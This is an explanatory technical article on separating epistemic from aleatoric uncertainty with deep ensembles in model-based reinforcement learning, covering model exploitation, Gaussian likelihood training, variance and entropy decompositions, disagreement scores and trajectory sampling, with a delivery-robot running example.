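# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with deep ensembles in model-based reinforcement learning

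## Learned models of the environment and the two ways they can be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, and uses those predictions to choose them. Some of the predictions will be wrong, so researchers want to estimate how far to trust each one. They often use a deep ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained separately on the same prediction task. Each network outputs a best guess and a spread around it. Researchers treat the spread as a sign of randomness in the environment, and differences between the networks' predictions as a sign of a lack of knowledge.

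### The agent and its model

At each time step the agent observes a state $s_t$, which for a robot might be its joint angles and velocities. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and yields a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. The rule by which the agent picks its action in each state is its policy. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

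$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged because it can vary even under a fixed policy, since the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The environment's dynamics are therefore in general a probability distribution over next states, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

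An agent can learn a good policy without ever estimating $p$. The price is experience: such model-free methods often need millions or billions of interactions, as Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out, and a physical robot wears out long before that. The alternative is to learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning. The agent records every transition it experiences, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network $f_\theta$ until its predictions match the record. In the simplest version the procedure minimises the mean squared error over $N$ recorded transitions:

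$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert s_{n+1} - f_\theta(s_n, a_n) \rVert^2$$

The network usually predicts the change in the state instead of the next state, which makes long predictions more stable. Many implementations also scale the error in each state variable by that variable's variance in the data. Velocities usually span a much wider range than positions, so without the scaling the network would fit velocities well but other variables poorly.

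The training loss includes only states that the agent has visited. As the agent improves, it acts more often in ways that earn reward, so the data becomes dense around that behaviour and stays sparse elsewhere. The training procedure does not constrain the network's predictions where data is sparse.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, sort the uses of a dynamics model into four groups. In planning at decision time, the agent simulates many candidate action sequences in the model, executes the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the resulting state. Engineers call this model predictive control. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, uses the model to generate training data. After each real step, the agent also simulates transitions from states it has visited before and learns from them as if they were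 real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Sutton left open what kind of model to use, and later researchers have used anything from tables of counts to deep ensembles. Because neural networks are differentiable, a third group of methods can pass gradients back through a chain of predictions to work out how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return. The last group uses short simulated trajectories to improve estimates of a state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from that state.

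### Model exploitation

In all four uses, an optimisation procedure uses the model to search for high predicted reward. It favours a prediction inflated by model error as much as an equally high prediction that is correct.

Lutter and colleagues trained dynamics models on 500 recorded episodes for each of several simulated tasks and then planned with them. In one task, a ball hangs from a cup on a string, and the agent has to swing the ball up and catch it. At every step, the planner simulated 200 candidate action sequences in the learned model. A common failure was a plan that sent the ball through the bottom of the cup. The simulator that produced the data does not let a ball pass through a wall, so the data contain no example of a ball inside one, and the network's predictions there are extrapolation. Yet the models did reproduce collisions between ball and cup when they only predicted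 trajectories forward. The flaw appeared only when a planner searched for actions that would get around the collision. The result was worse with a simulated humanoid. The planner found actions that, according to the model, let the figure float in mid-air, and the predicted reward exceeded the reward obtained at nearly every time step. Planning with the true simulator rarely overestimated the reward.

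Optimising a plan or policy against a learned model tends to favour errors that make the plan or policy look better than it is. This is called model exploitation, and it happens even when the model is right on average. Suppose that 200 candidate plans are all worth exactly 10, and that the model's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is then 10, but the highest of the 200, which the planner picks, will on average be about 12.7. Real errors are neither independent nor equally large everywhere. Their uneven size makes the problem worse, because the largest errors tend to occur where data are scarce, and the winning candidate will often come from there. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), by Thanard Kurutach and colleagues, reports that with a single learned model, the policy often exploited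 regions with little training data.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this effect planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likening it to the way a statistical model can fit accidents of its sample. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi$ has the higher expected return under the model and $\pi'$ has the higher expected return in the environment. The paper also proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that exploitability is very hard to avoid. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, a model either ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or reverses at least one pair, except in degenerate cases where every policy earns the same return. Some reversals are negligible, so in practice the size of the error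 matters more than its existence. Frauenknecht and colleagues measure the error as the model's predicted return minus the policy's actual return.

A low average error on held-out data offers little protection against bad plans. Lutter and colleagues found that mean squared error poorly predicted how well a planner would do with a given model. In the ball-and-cup task, only a coarse time step produced high reward, although its prediction error was ten times that of finer ones. After the collision, the exact path of the ball hardly matters, so long as the ball cannot pass through the cup. An agent therefore needs to know where its model is wrong, which it cannot learn from an average over the data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data and retraining whenever a plan exploits the model, if the task permits.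 But a robot may have to fall down a staircase to collect that data, whereas an estimate of uncertainty would give a warning before the fall.

### Noise and ignorance

For example, a delivery robot might work in an office building where the floor of one corridor is slippery at random. The same motor command moves the robot forward one metre 90% of the time and half a metre the other 10%. At the end of the corridor is a room the robot has never entered. The robot cannot predict exactly where its next command will take it in the corridor, because the outcome is random, or in the room, because it has no data from there.

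In the corridor the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the environment itself, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. After ten thousand crossings the robot can know the odds of a slip very precisely and still not know whether the next command will produce one. In the room the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about the environment, which more data can reduce, and the floor may turn out to be perfectly regular. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same contrast with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds that "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle that question, while nothing settles a coin toss in advance, yet the probability is one half in both cases and so does not show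 which kind of uncertainty is present.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes of data that separate cleanly once the learner measures a second feature. Similarly, the robot's slips remain noise as long as its sensors are fixed, but adding a moisture sensor might let it predict them. The uncertainty would then turn out to be epistemic, because it came from missing information about water.

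The phrase "more data can reduce" raises a harder problem because it doesn't specify which data. Ten thousand more trips along the corridor may teach the robot nothing about the room. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical example with two places to take a measurement. Every measurement at the first is a fair coin flip, while every measurement at the second returns the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner trains only on data from the first place and must predict a measurement at the second. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which here is the amount by which learning the hidden bit would reduce uncertainty about the predicted measurement. It stays at one bit however much training data the learner collects, but a single measurement at the second place reduces it to zero.

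Young concludes that one cannot call an uncertainty reducible without naming a way of collecting data, and distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. The construction is an extreme case, since rooms in one building usually have something in common with the corridors, but a milder form of the problem remains when the training data includes some from the room. If that share is a small $\eta$ and the measurements in the room are noisy, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the amount of data the learner needs grows as $1/\eta$. An agent that chooses its own actions can drive into the room and collect the missing data, but this is impossible in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset with no further interaction.

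### Why the difference matters for action

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when an agent can decline to decide, wait, or act to learn more. A robot that makes thousands of decisions in the same building can usually do at least one of these. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that an agent that must decide immediately should weigh each outcome by its probability, whatever the source of the uncertainty. They accept that this may hold for a forced, one-off decision.

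If the environment is noisy, the agent needs a plan that tolerates the noise. The robot should cross the corridor slowly, keep well away from the stairwell, and choose a route that still works if it slips. If the model is uncertain because it lacks data, the agent should either collect more or avoid the situations the data doesn't cover, depending on what the agent is doing. *COPlanner* (2023), a method for Dyna-style learning, does both with one uncertainty estimate. It uses the estimate as a penalty when the agent trains on simulated transitions, so that the policy avoids situations where the model is probably wrong, and as a bonus when the agent acts in the real environment, so that it visits those situations and collects the missing data.

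Mistaking one kind of uncertainty for the other leads to bad decisions in both directions. If the robot treats the slippery corridor as something it has yet to learn, it will keep returning when it explores, because no number of crossings makes the slips predictable. When it is being cautious, it will avoid the corridor even though it could cross safely at low speed. If it treats the unvisited room as merely noisy, it will plan as if its model's probabilities for the room were based on data, which is another case of model exploitation, even though the predictions now include error bars.

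### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

Researchers wanted models that estimate their own uncertainty well before deep learning, and Jeff Schneider was using such estimates for safer control in 1996. For years they preferred Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the stored data, with error bars that widen as the input gets further from the data. The best-known example in this field is PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off between Gaussian processes and neural networks. Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data, but they scale poorly to states with many dimensions, and the usual versions assume smooth dynamics, which fails when a robot's foot hits the floor. Neural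 networks can handle large datasets and abrupt changes, but most of those in use predicted a single state with no error bar, and they overfitted the small datasets that an agent has early in learning. Ensembles of neural networks offered a compromise. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles of networks with predicted variances for general prediction tasks in 2017. Kurutach and colleagues trained policies on an ensemble of dynamics models in 2018, and later that year Chua and colleagues combined predicted variances with an ensemble for planning. They found that five networks were enough for all their experiments. Frauenknecht and colleagues still build on this design, known as the probabilistic ensemble, in 2026.

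Using a deep ensemble to separate the two kinds of uncertainty raises two questions. The first is whether disagreement between the networks tracks ignorance and their predicted variance tracks noise. Young doubts that disagreement tracks ignorance, and argues that it mostly reflects how the networks were trained. The second is whether an agent that acts on the separation makes better or safer decisions, which it could do even if the separation were inaccurate. Lutter and colleagues observe that most experiments with these models use deterministic simulators, which have no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate, and that a predicted variance can still help there because it makes the model harder to exploit.

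## How an ensemble is trained and how one prediction's uncertainty is split

Each member of a probabilistic ensemble outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every state variable, which define a normal (Gaussian) distribution over that variable's next value. The method for training and combining the members comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It has changed little since then, and Sharma and Precup still train their dynamics model in much the same way in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026). Chua and colleagues call their planning method PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling).

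### The Gaussian likelihood loss

The mean squared error cannot train a variance, because the variance does not appear in it. The training procedure therefore minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to the next state on record. For one state variable with recorded next value $s'$, this is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_\theta^2(s,a) + \frac{\left(s' - \mu_\theta(s,a)\right)^2}{2\,\sigma_\theta^2(s,a)} + \text{constant}$$

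The fraction is the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance, so a large error adds less to the loss if the network also predicted a large variance. Minimizing the fraction alone would drive the variance towards infinity, but the logarithm prevents this because it grows with the variance. If the mean misses by 2, for example, the loss without its constant is 2.00 at a variance of 1, falls to its minimum of 1.19 at a variance of 4, which is the square of the error, and rises to 1.51 at a variance of 16.

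If the data contain many transitions from nearly the same state and action, the loss is lowest when $\mu$ is the average outcome and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from it. In the delivery robot's slippery corridor, where a command moves the robot one metre 90% of the time and half a metre otherwise, $\mu$ is 0.95 metres and $\sigma$ is 0.15 metres. The network can therefore learn the noise level from the scatter of the data, without a separate measurement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues justify the loss more generally by noting that the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that no predicted distribution scores better on average than the true one.

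The predicted variance also includes error in the predicted mean. For a given state and action, the expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean. A network too small to fit the dynamics will therefore predict a variance above zero even in an environment without noise. Training the variance can also fail in practice for reasons the formula does not show.

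Each member is also restricted to predicting a Gaussian, which Chua and colleagues consider reasonable if the randomness has a single peak. The corridor's randomness has more than one, so the best-fitting Gaussian gives a probability of about 36% to the robot landing between 0.6 and 0.9 metres ahead, where it never lands. PETS also uses a separate variance for each state variable and no covariances, so a single member cannot express that a slip changes the robot's position and speed together.

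### The variance far from the data

Training constrains the predicted variance no more than the mean at states the agent has not visited. Chua and colleagues found that the variance at these states sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes grew towards infinity, either of which can ruin a plan. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, the variance is bounded and changes smoothly.

Their remedy is to keep the variance within the range that occurs on the training data. The network outputs the logarithm of the variance, $v$, and two steps squeeze it between an upper limit $v_{\max}$ and a lower limit $v_{\min}$:

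$$v' = v_{\max} - \operatorname{softplus}(v_{\max} - v), \qquad v'' = v_{\min} + \operatorname{softplus}(v' - v_{\min})$$

The softplus function, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and close to zero when $x$ is very negative. If $v$ is well below the upper limit, the first step leaves it almost unchanged. If $v$ is far above, the softplus term is close to zero and $v'$ is almost exactly $v_{\max}$. The second step does the same at the lower end. The limits are trainable, and a small penalty in the loss keeps the upper one from rising and the lower one from falling. A hard cut-off would also keep the variance in range, but its gradient would be zero outside the limits, so the network could not learn to bring $v$ back within them.

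Chua and colleagues report that the limits helped significantly, but the limits don't make the variance correct. In the room that the delivery robot has never entered, the predicted variance will fall within the range of noise levels in the corridors, whatever the room's floor is like. The variance therefore can't be used to detect that the model has no data there, which requires comparing several networks.

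### Several networks trained separately

The members share one architecture, but each starts training from different random parameters and goes through the data in a different random order. Where data are dense, minimizing the loss moves all the members towards the same predictions. Where there are no data, each member's prediction depends on its starting parameters and on how its fit extrapolates. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, sampled from two intervals with a gap between them. Their members agree near the points and tend to disagree far from them.

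Many researchers also give each member its own version of the dataset by drawing $N$ transitions at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded. This is the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. A given transition appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$, so each member loses more than a third of the distinct data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks perform worse, and that random starts and shuffling were enough. Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, also rely on starts and shuffling alone. PETS does use the bootstrap, as do Sharma and Precup, who argue that independent resampling is what makes the disagreement genuine. Their argument has some merit, because disagreement between bootstrap samples reflects how much the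 data leave undetermined, whereas disagreement from random starts reflects how someone chose to initialise the networks, which is close to Young's complaint. But a bootstrap sample adds no transitions from places the agent has never been, so even a bootstrapped ensemble depends largely on its random starts when predicting far from the data.

The original recipe also included adversarial training, which trains each network on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, as well as the original ones. This was meant to smooth the predictions around each data point. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as optional, and PETS omits it.

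To make one prediction, the ensemble treats its $B$ members as equally likely to be right. The result is a mixture of $B$ normal distributions:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_b(s,a),\, \sigma_b^2(s,a)\right)$$

A mixture can have several peaks even though each member has only one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compare the effects of likelihood training and ensembling on 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$. Five networks trained on squared error, with uncertainty measured only by the spread of their predictions, gave worse uncertainty estimates than a single network trained on the likelihood. Five networks trained on the likelihood gave better estimates still, especially away from the training points.

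### Ensembles and Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the textbook way to represent ignorance about a model. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's parameters and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameters that explain the data well. Predictions are then averaged over the posterior. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, and an ensemble can be seen as a crude substitute that uses five parameter settings in place of the whole posterior.

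Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian and distinguish its averaging from Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and, with enough data, puts nearly all its weight on the best one. An ensemble keeps equal weights throughout. They expect it to do better when none of the candidates is true, which is the usual situation for a robot with friction and contacts. However, nothing guarantees that five separately trained networks differ as much as models sampled from a posterior would.

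In 2018, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed a partial fix called randomised priors. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with random parameters that never change. Training makes the sum fit the data, so the fixed network has little effect where data are dense. Elsewhere, the differences between the members' fixed networks keep their predictions apart. This matters most when all the recorded transitions have the same outcome, because every bootstrap sample then has that outcome too and resampling produces no disagreement anywhere.

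### Splitting the variance

The variance of the mixture separates into two parts by the law of total variance. Suppose that one first picks a member at random and then draws a next state from that member's distribution. The expected value of $s'$ is the average of the means, $\bar\mu$. The expected value of $s'^2$ under member $b$ is $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2$, so the variance of the draw is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \left(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \left(\mu_b - \bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

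The aleatoric part is the mean of the members' predicted variances, which is the scatter that would remain if one knew which member was correct. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' predicted means. For several state variables, Sharma and Precup write the same equation with covariance matrices instead of variances.

Splitting the uncertainty requires several networks that each output a mean and a variance. A single network with a variance output has only one mean, so its epistemic part is always zero. If the networks in an ensemble output only means, there is no aleatoric part, and their disagreement is the only estimate of uncertainty even in a noisy environment.

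An ensemble of five models predicts the robot's next position in metres in two states. In state A, the means are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and every member predicts a variance of 2.00. The variance of the means is 0.02, so the total is 2.02. In state B, the means are 0, 2, −1, 3 and 1, and every member predicts a variance of 0.04. The variance of the means is 2.00, so the total is 2.04.

Splitting the variance shows that the robot should act differently in the two states, which the totals alone would not reveal. In state A, about 99% of the variance is noise on which the members agree, so collecting more data would not help, and the robot should slow down and leave room for the scatter. In state B, about 98% of the variance is disagreement. Each member predicts a precise outcome, and at most one of them can be close to right. The robot should collect data there if it is free to explore,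 and otherwise stay away.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty by how thinly a distribution spreads its probability, and a similar split holds for it. For a normal distribution the entropy is $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. Writing $H$ for entropy and $p_b$ for the distribution that member $b$ predicts, the epistemic part is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members:

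$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_b p_b\right] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H[p_b] \;=\; I(s'; b)$$

The result is the mutual information between the next state and the identity of the member, the same measure as in Young's example, with the right member in place of the hidden bit. (Whether that is a good measure of ignorance is a matter of dispute.)

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) brought both splits to model-based reinforcement learning. It used a Bayesian neural network instead of an ensemble, with an approximate posterior over the parameters $W$ and an extra random input that represents noise. Replacing a draw from the posterior with a randomly chosen ensemble member gives the ensemble formulas. One reviewer of the PETS paper by Chua and colleagues asked them to acknowledge this earlier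 work, and another remarked that they stress the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty but never really use it.

The entropy split comes from active learning, the problem of choosing which data to collect next. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, derive it by asking how much an observation of $s'$ would reduce uncertainty about the parameters:

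$$H(W) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[H(W \mid s')\right] = I(W; s') = H(s') - \mathbb{E}_{W}\!\left[H(s' \mid W)\right]$$

The left side is the quantity of interest, but it involves the entropy of a distribution over thousands of parameters. The right side has the same value because mutual information is symmetric, and it involves only predictions of the next state. The most informative place to collect data is therefore where the epistemic part is highest.

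The 2018 paper tests this on three small problems. In each, new batches of data were selected 150 times, by either mutual information or total entropy. Selecting by mutual information led to better predictions on two problems, with an average test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57 in a simulated river and −1.79 against −1.92 on a curve with uneven noise. On the third, the two methods performed almost equally because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together.

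Entropy is harder to compute than variance because the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no closed formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimate it from random samples and warn that this becomes difficult when the state has many dimensions. The two splits also behave differently when disagreement is large. The mutual information cannot exceed $\log B$ (about 1.61 for five members), which is the information needed to identify one of $B$ equally likely members. In state B it is already about 1.58 because the five distributions barely overlap. Moving the means ten times further apart would raise the variance of the means from 2 to 200 but the mutual information only to 1.61. Either measure can flag large disagreement, but only the variance still shows how far apart the predictions are.

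### Other measures of disagreement

Researchers have used many other scores, and they do not all measure the same thing. Several build on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two normal distributions it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{N}_1 \,\|\, \mathcal{N}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right]$$

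Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences from each member to the whole mixture. This sum equals $B$ times the mutual information, so it has no closed form either. The simplest workaround is to average the divergence over all pairs of members, but KL divergence is not symmetric. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 0.04 and 4, the divergence is 1.8 in one direction and 47 in the other.

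Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, use a symmetric alternative, the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence. For each pair of members, they construct a normal distribution between the two, whose inverse variance is the average of the pair's inverse variances. They then average the KL divergences from the two members to this distribution. The result has a closed formula, which matters because their algorithm computes the score at every simulated step. Pan and colleagues choose one member at random, merge the others into a single normal distribution with the mean and variance of their mixture, and compute the KL divergence from the chosen member to it.

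*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) collects the uncertainty scores used in offline reinforcement learning. MOReL takes the largest distance between any two members' means. MOPO uses only the variances, taking the largest that any member predicts. LOMPO draws a next state from one member and measures how much that state's log-likelihood varies across the members. The paper also includes the total variance of the mixture, which adds epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

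The table shows most of these scores for states A and B, and for a state C in which all five means are 1.0 but the predicted variances are 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4.

| Score | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Mean of the predicted variances | 2.00 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Total variance | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Mutual information | 0.005 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
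| KL divergence, average over pairs | 0.01 | 62.5 | 0.41 |
| Geometric Jensen-Shannon, average over pairs | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.13 |
| One member against the rest, average over members | 0.008 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Largest distance between means | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest predicted variance | 2.00 | 0.04 | 4.00 |

In state C the members agree on where the robot will end up on average, but not on how widely it will scatter. This disagreement also reflects ignorance, since more data would settle it. But the variance of the means is zero, so the law of total variance counts all the uncertainty in state C as noise. The divergences and the mutual information do register the disagreement. The omission hardly matters to an agent that needs only the average position, but it matters to one that must avoid a stairwell three metres beyond that average. The chance of reaching the stairwell is about 1 in 90,000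 under the member with a variance of 0.5, and about 1 in 15 under the member with a variance of 4.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that the divergences also depend on the predicted variance, which appears in their denominators. If every member in state B predicted a variance of 0.0004 instead of 0.04, the average KL divergence would rise from 62.5 to 6,250, even with the same means. Far from the data, the predicted variance is arbitrary within its limits, so the score is arbitrary too and can be very large or fairly small. Divergences do have the advantage of being unitless. The variance of the means depends on the units of each variable, so when a state includes both positions and velocities, whichever variable has the larger numbers will dominate the sum unless the variables are rescaled.

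The largest predicted variance is fifty times higher in state A, where the members agree, than in state B, so it ranks the two states in the wrong order as a measure of ignorance. MOPO still performed well with it. The environments in this line of work were deterministic, as Lu and colleagues note, so they had no states like A, with a lot of real noise and hardly any ignorance.

### How rough an estimate from five members is

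Ensembles usually have five members, the default that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend. In their results on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, the error of the averaged prediction fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. Five members therefore seem enough for the averaged prediction, but estimating how much the members' predictions differ takes many more.

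Suppose that each new member's mean is a draw from a normal distribution, and that the quantity of interest is the variance of that distribution, which one would find by training an unlimited number of members. The sample variance of $B$ draws has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{B-1}}$$

With five members, the standard error is 71% of the true value. The estimate would lie between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value in 95 out of 100 ensembles, so two ensembles trained on the same data could easily differ by a factor of five in the uncertainty they assign to the same state. Ten members reduce the standard error to 47%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200. Dividing by $B$ instead of $B-1$, as the formula for the split does, also makes the estimate 20% too low on average with five members. This bias matters for calibrated error bars but not for comparing states with each other.

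The estimate is less rough when a score combines many state variables whose errors are not strongly correlated. It is good enough to detect the hundredfold difference between states A and B, but not to tell whether one corridor is twice as unfamiliar as another. Even a perfect estimate would only measure how much an unlimited number of such networks disagree. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, adding members will not reveal the error.

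Scores that take a maximum also tend to grow with the number of members. The expected distance between the largest and the smallest of five normal draws is 2.3 standard deviations, and with ten draws it is 3.1, so a warning threshold tuned for five members will trigger too many warnings with ten. Lu and colleagues found this effect on two simulated robots. As they added members, the distributions of the largest predicted variance, the largest distance between means and the one-against-the-rest score shifted, while the total variance and its square root stayed much more stable.

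They found no single best number of members. Adding members improved or worsened the match between score and model error depending on the robot, the data and the score. An automatic search that could choose any number from 1 to 15 for each of twelve datasets picked between 6 and 13. The search optimized for high return, not accurate uncertainty, so it does not show how many members the split needs. It does suggest that using five members, or the seven that MOPO uses for its penalty, is based more on convention than on evidence.

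## How the two kinds of uncertainty are carried through many steps

A planner usually needs more than one prediction, so it feeds each predicted state back into the dynamics model with the next action. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. The formulas for splitting one prediction's uncertainty assume that the agent knows the current state exactly, but from the second step on, the model's input is its own earlier output.

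### Why a one-step split is not enough

Suppose every prediction places the robot 1 cm too far forward. After 20 steps the simulated robot is 20 cm ahead of the real one. If the dynamics also increase any deviation by 10% per step, as with a pole that has started to tip over, the gap reaches 57 cm. The gap can grow even faster if the rollout reaches states where the model has no data.

Adding up the uncertainty of the individual steps does not work either. Suppose the delivery robot simulates 20 forward commands in a long hall it has never entered. Its five ensemble members predict that each command moves it 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and all five predict a noise variance of 0.02. The variance of the means, which measures the members' disagreement, is also 0.02, so the one-step uncertainty is half aleatoric and half epistemic. Over 20 steps, independent noise adds up to a variance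 of 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. But a member that is wrong about the distance per command is wrong in the same direction every time. The members therefore put the robot at 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 metres. The variance of these positions is 8.0, which is 20 times the sum of the one-step values. In this example, the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the variance from disagreement grows in proportion to its square.

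Noise and ignorance also interact. A random slip in the corridor may carry the simulated robot through the door of the unvisited room, where the model's predictions are uncertain for lack of data. This uncertainty does not arise in rollouts without a slip.

### Trajectory sampling

PETS carries both kinds of uncertainty forward by simulation. For each candidate action sequence, Chua and colleagues start 20 copies of the current state and assign an ensemble member to each. At every step, the algorithm samples each copy's next state from the assigned member's predicted distribution. The action sequence's score is the average reward over the 20 trajectories. The trajectories can separate into clusters, so this method can represent outcome distributions with several peaks.

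Trajectory sampling has two versions. TS1 draws a new ensemble member for each trajectory at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same member for the whole trajectory. Chua and colleagues justify TS∞ by assuming that the environment's dynamics do not change over time, so each trajectory should follow a single model of them.

In the hall, TS1 draws each step from a mixture with a variance of 0.04, half from noise and half from disagreement. After 20 steps the variance is 0.80, which is twice the real noise. It is still less than a tenth of the total uncertainty of 8.40, because the errors of successive members largely cancel. If the robot really moves 1.2 metres per command, it ends at 24 metres, about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre of the simulated trajectories. Under TS∞, a fifth of the trajectories end near 24 metres.

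TS∞ also lets us split the uncertainty into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average variance among trajectories of the same member, and the epistemic part is the variance between the members' averages. In the hall, these are 0.40 and 8.0. TS1 doesn't allow this split because its trajectories don't belong to any one member. Yet most recent methods redraw the member at each step, as TS1 does, according to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025).

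Even under TS∞, the split separates variation within each ensemble member from variation between members, whatever the cause. If a simulated slip carries some of a member's trajectories into the unvisited room, and that member's predictions there are wildly wrong, the resulting scatter counts as aleatoric, even though more data from the room would remove it.

### The grid of models and noise draws

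TS∞ resembles a more general method that Depeweg and colleagues used in 2018 with their Bayesian neural network. They draw $M$ sets of network parameters from the approximate posterior and simulate $N$ rollouts with each set, redrawing only the noise. For each time step $t$ this gives a grid of costs $c_{m,n}(t)$, where a cost is a negative reward, with one row per model and one column per noise draw. If $\bar c_m(t)$ is the average of row $m$, the split is

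$$\text{aleatoric}(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \operatorname{Var}_n\!\left[c_{m,n}(t)\right], \qquad \text{epistemic}(t) = \operatorname{Var}_m\!\left[\bar c_m(t)\right]$$

Each ensemble member supplies one row. The same formulas work for positions or any other quantity, but splitting the uncertainty in the reward leaves out uncertainty that makes no difference to the agent. If the robot earns the same reward anywhere in the hall, members that place it at 16 and 24 metres predict the same reward, and the epistemic part is zero. If there is a staircase at 22 metres, their predicted rewards differ widely and the epistemic part is large.

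Depeweg and colleagues add both parts to the expected cost that the policy should minimise:

$$J = \sum_{t} \left( \bar c(t) + \sqrt{\beta^2\, \text{epistemic}(t) + \gamma^2\, \text{aleatoric}(t)} \right)$$

Here $\bar c(t)$ is the average over the whole grid, $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy avoids epistemic uncertainty, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it avoids aleatoric uncertainty. If $\beta = \gamma$, the penalty depends only on the total variance. The penalty applies to each step instead of to the total cost because this is stricter, since fluctuations at different steps can cancel in the total.

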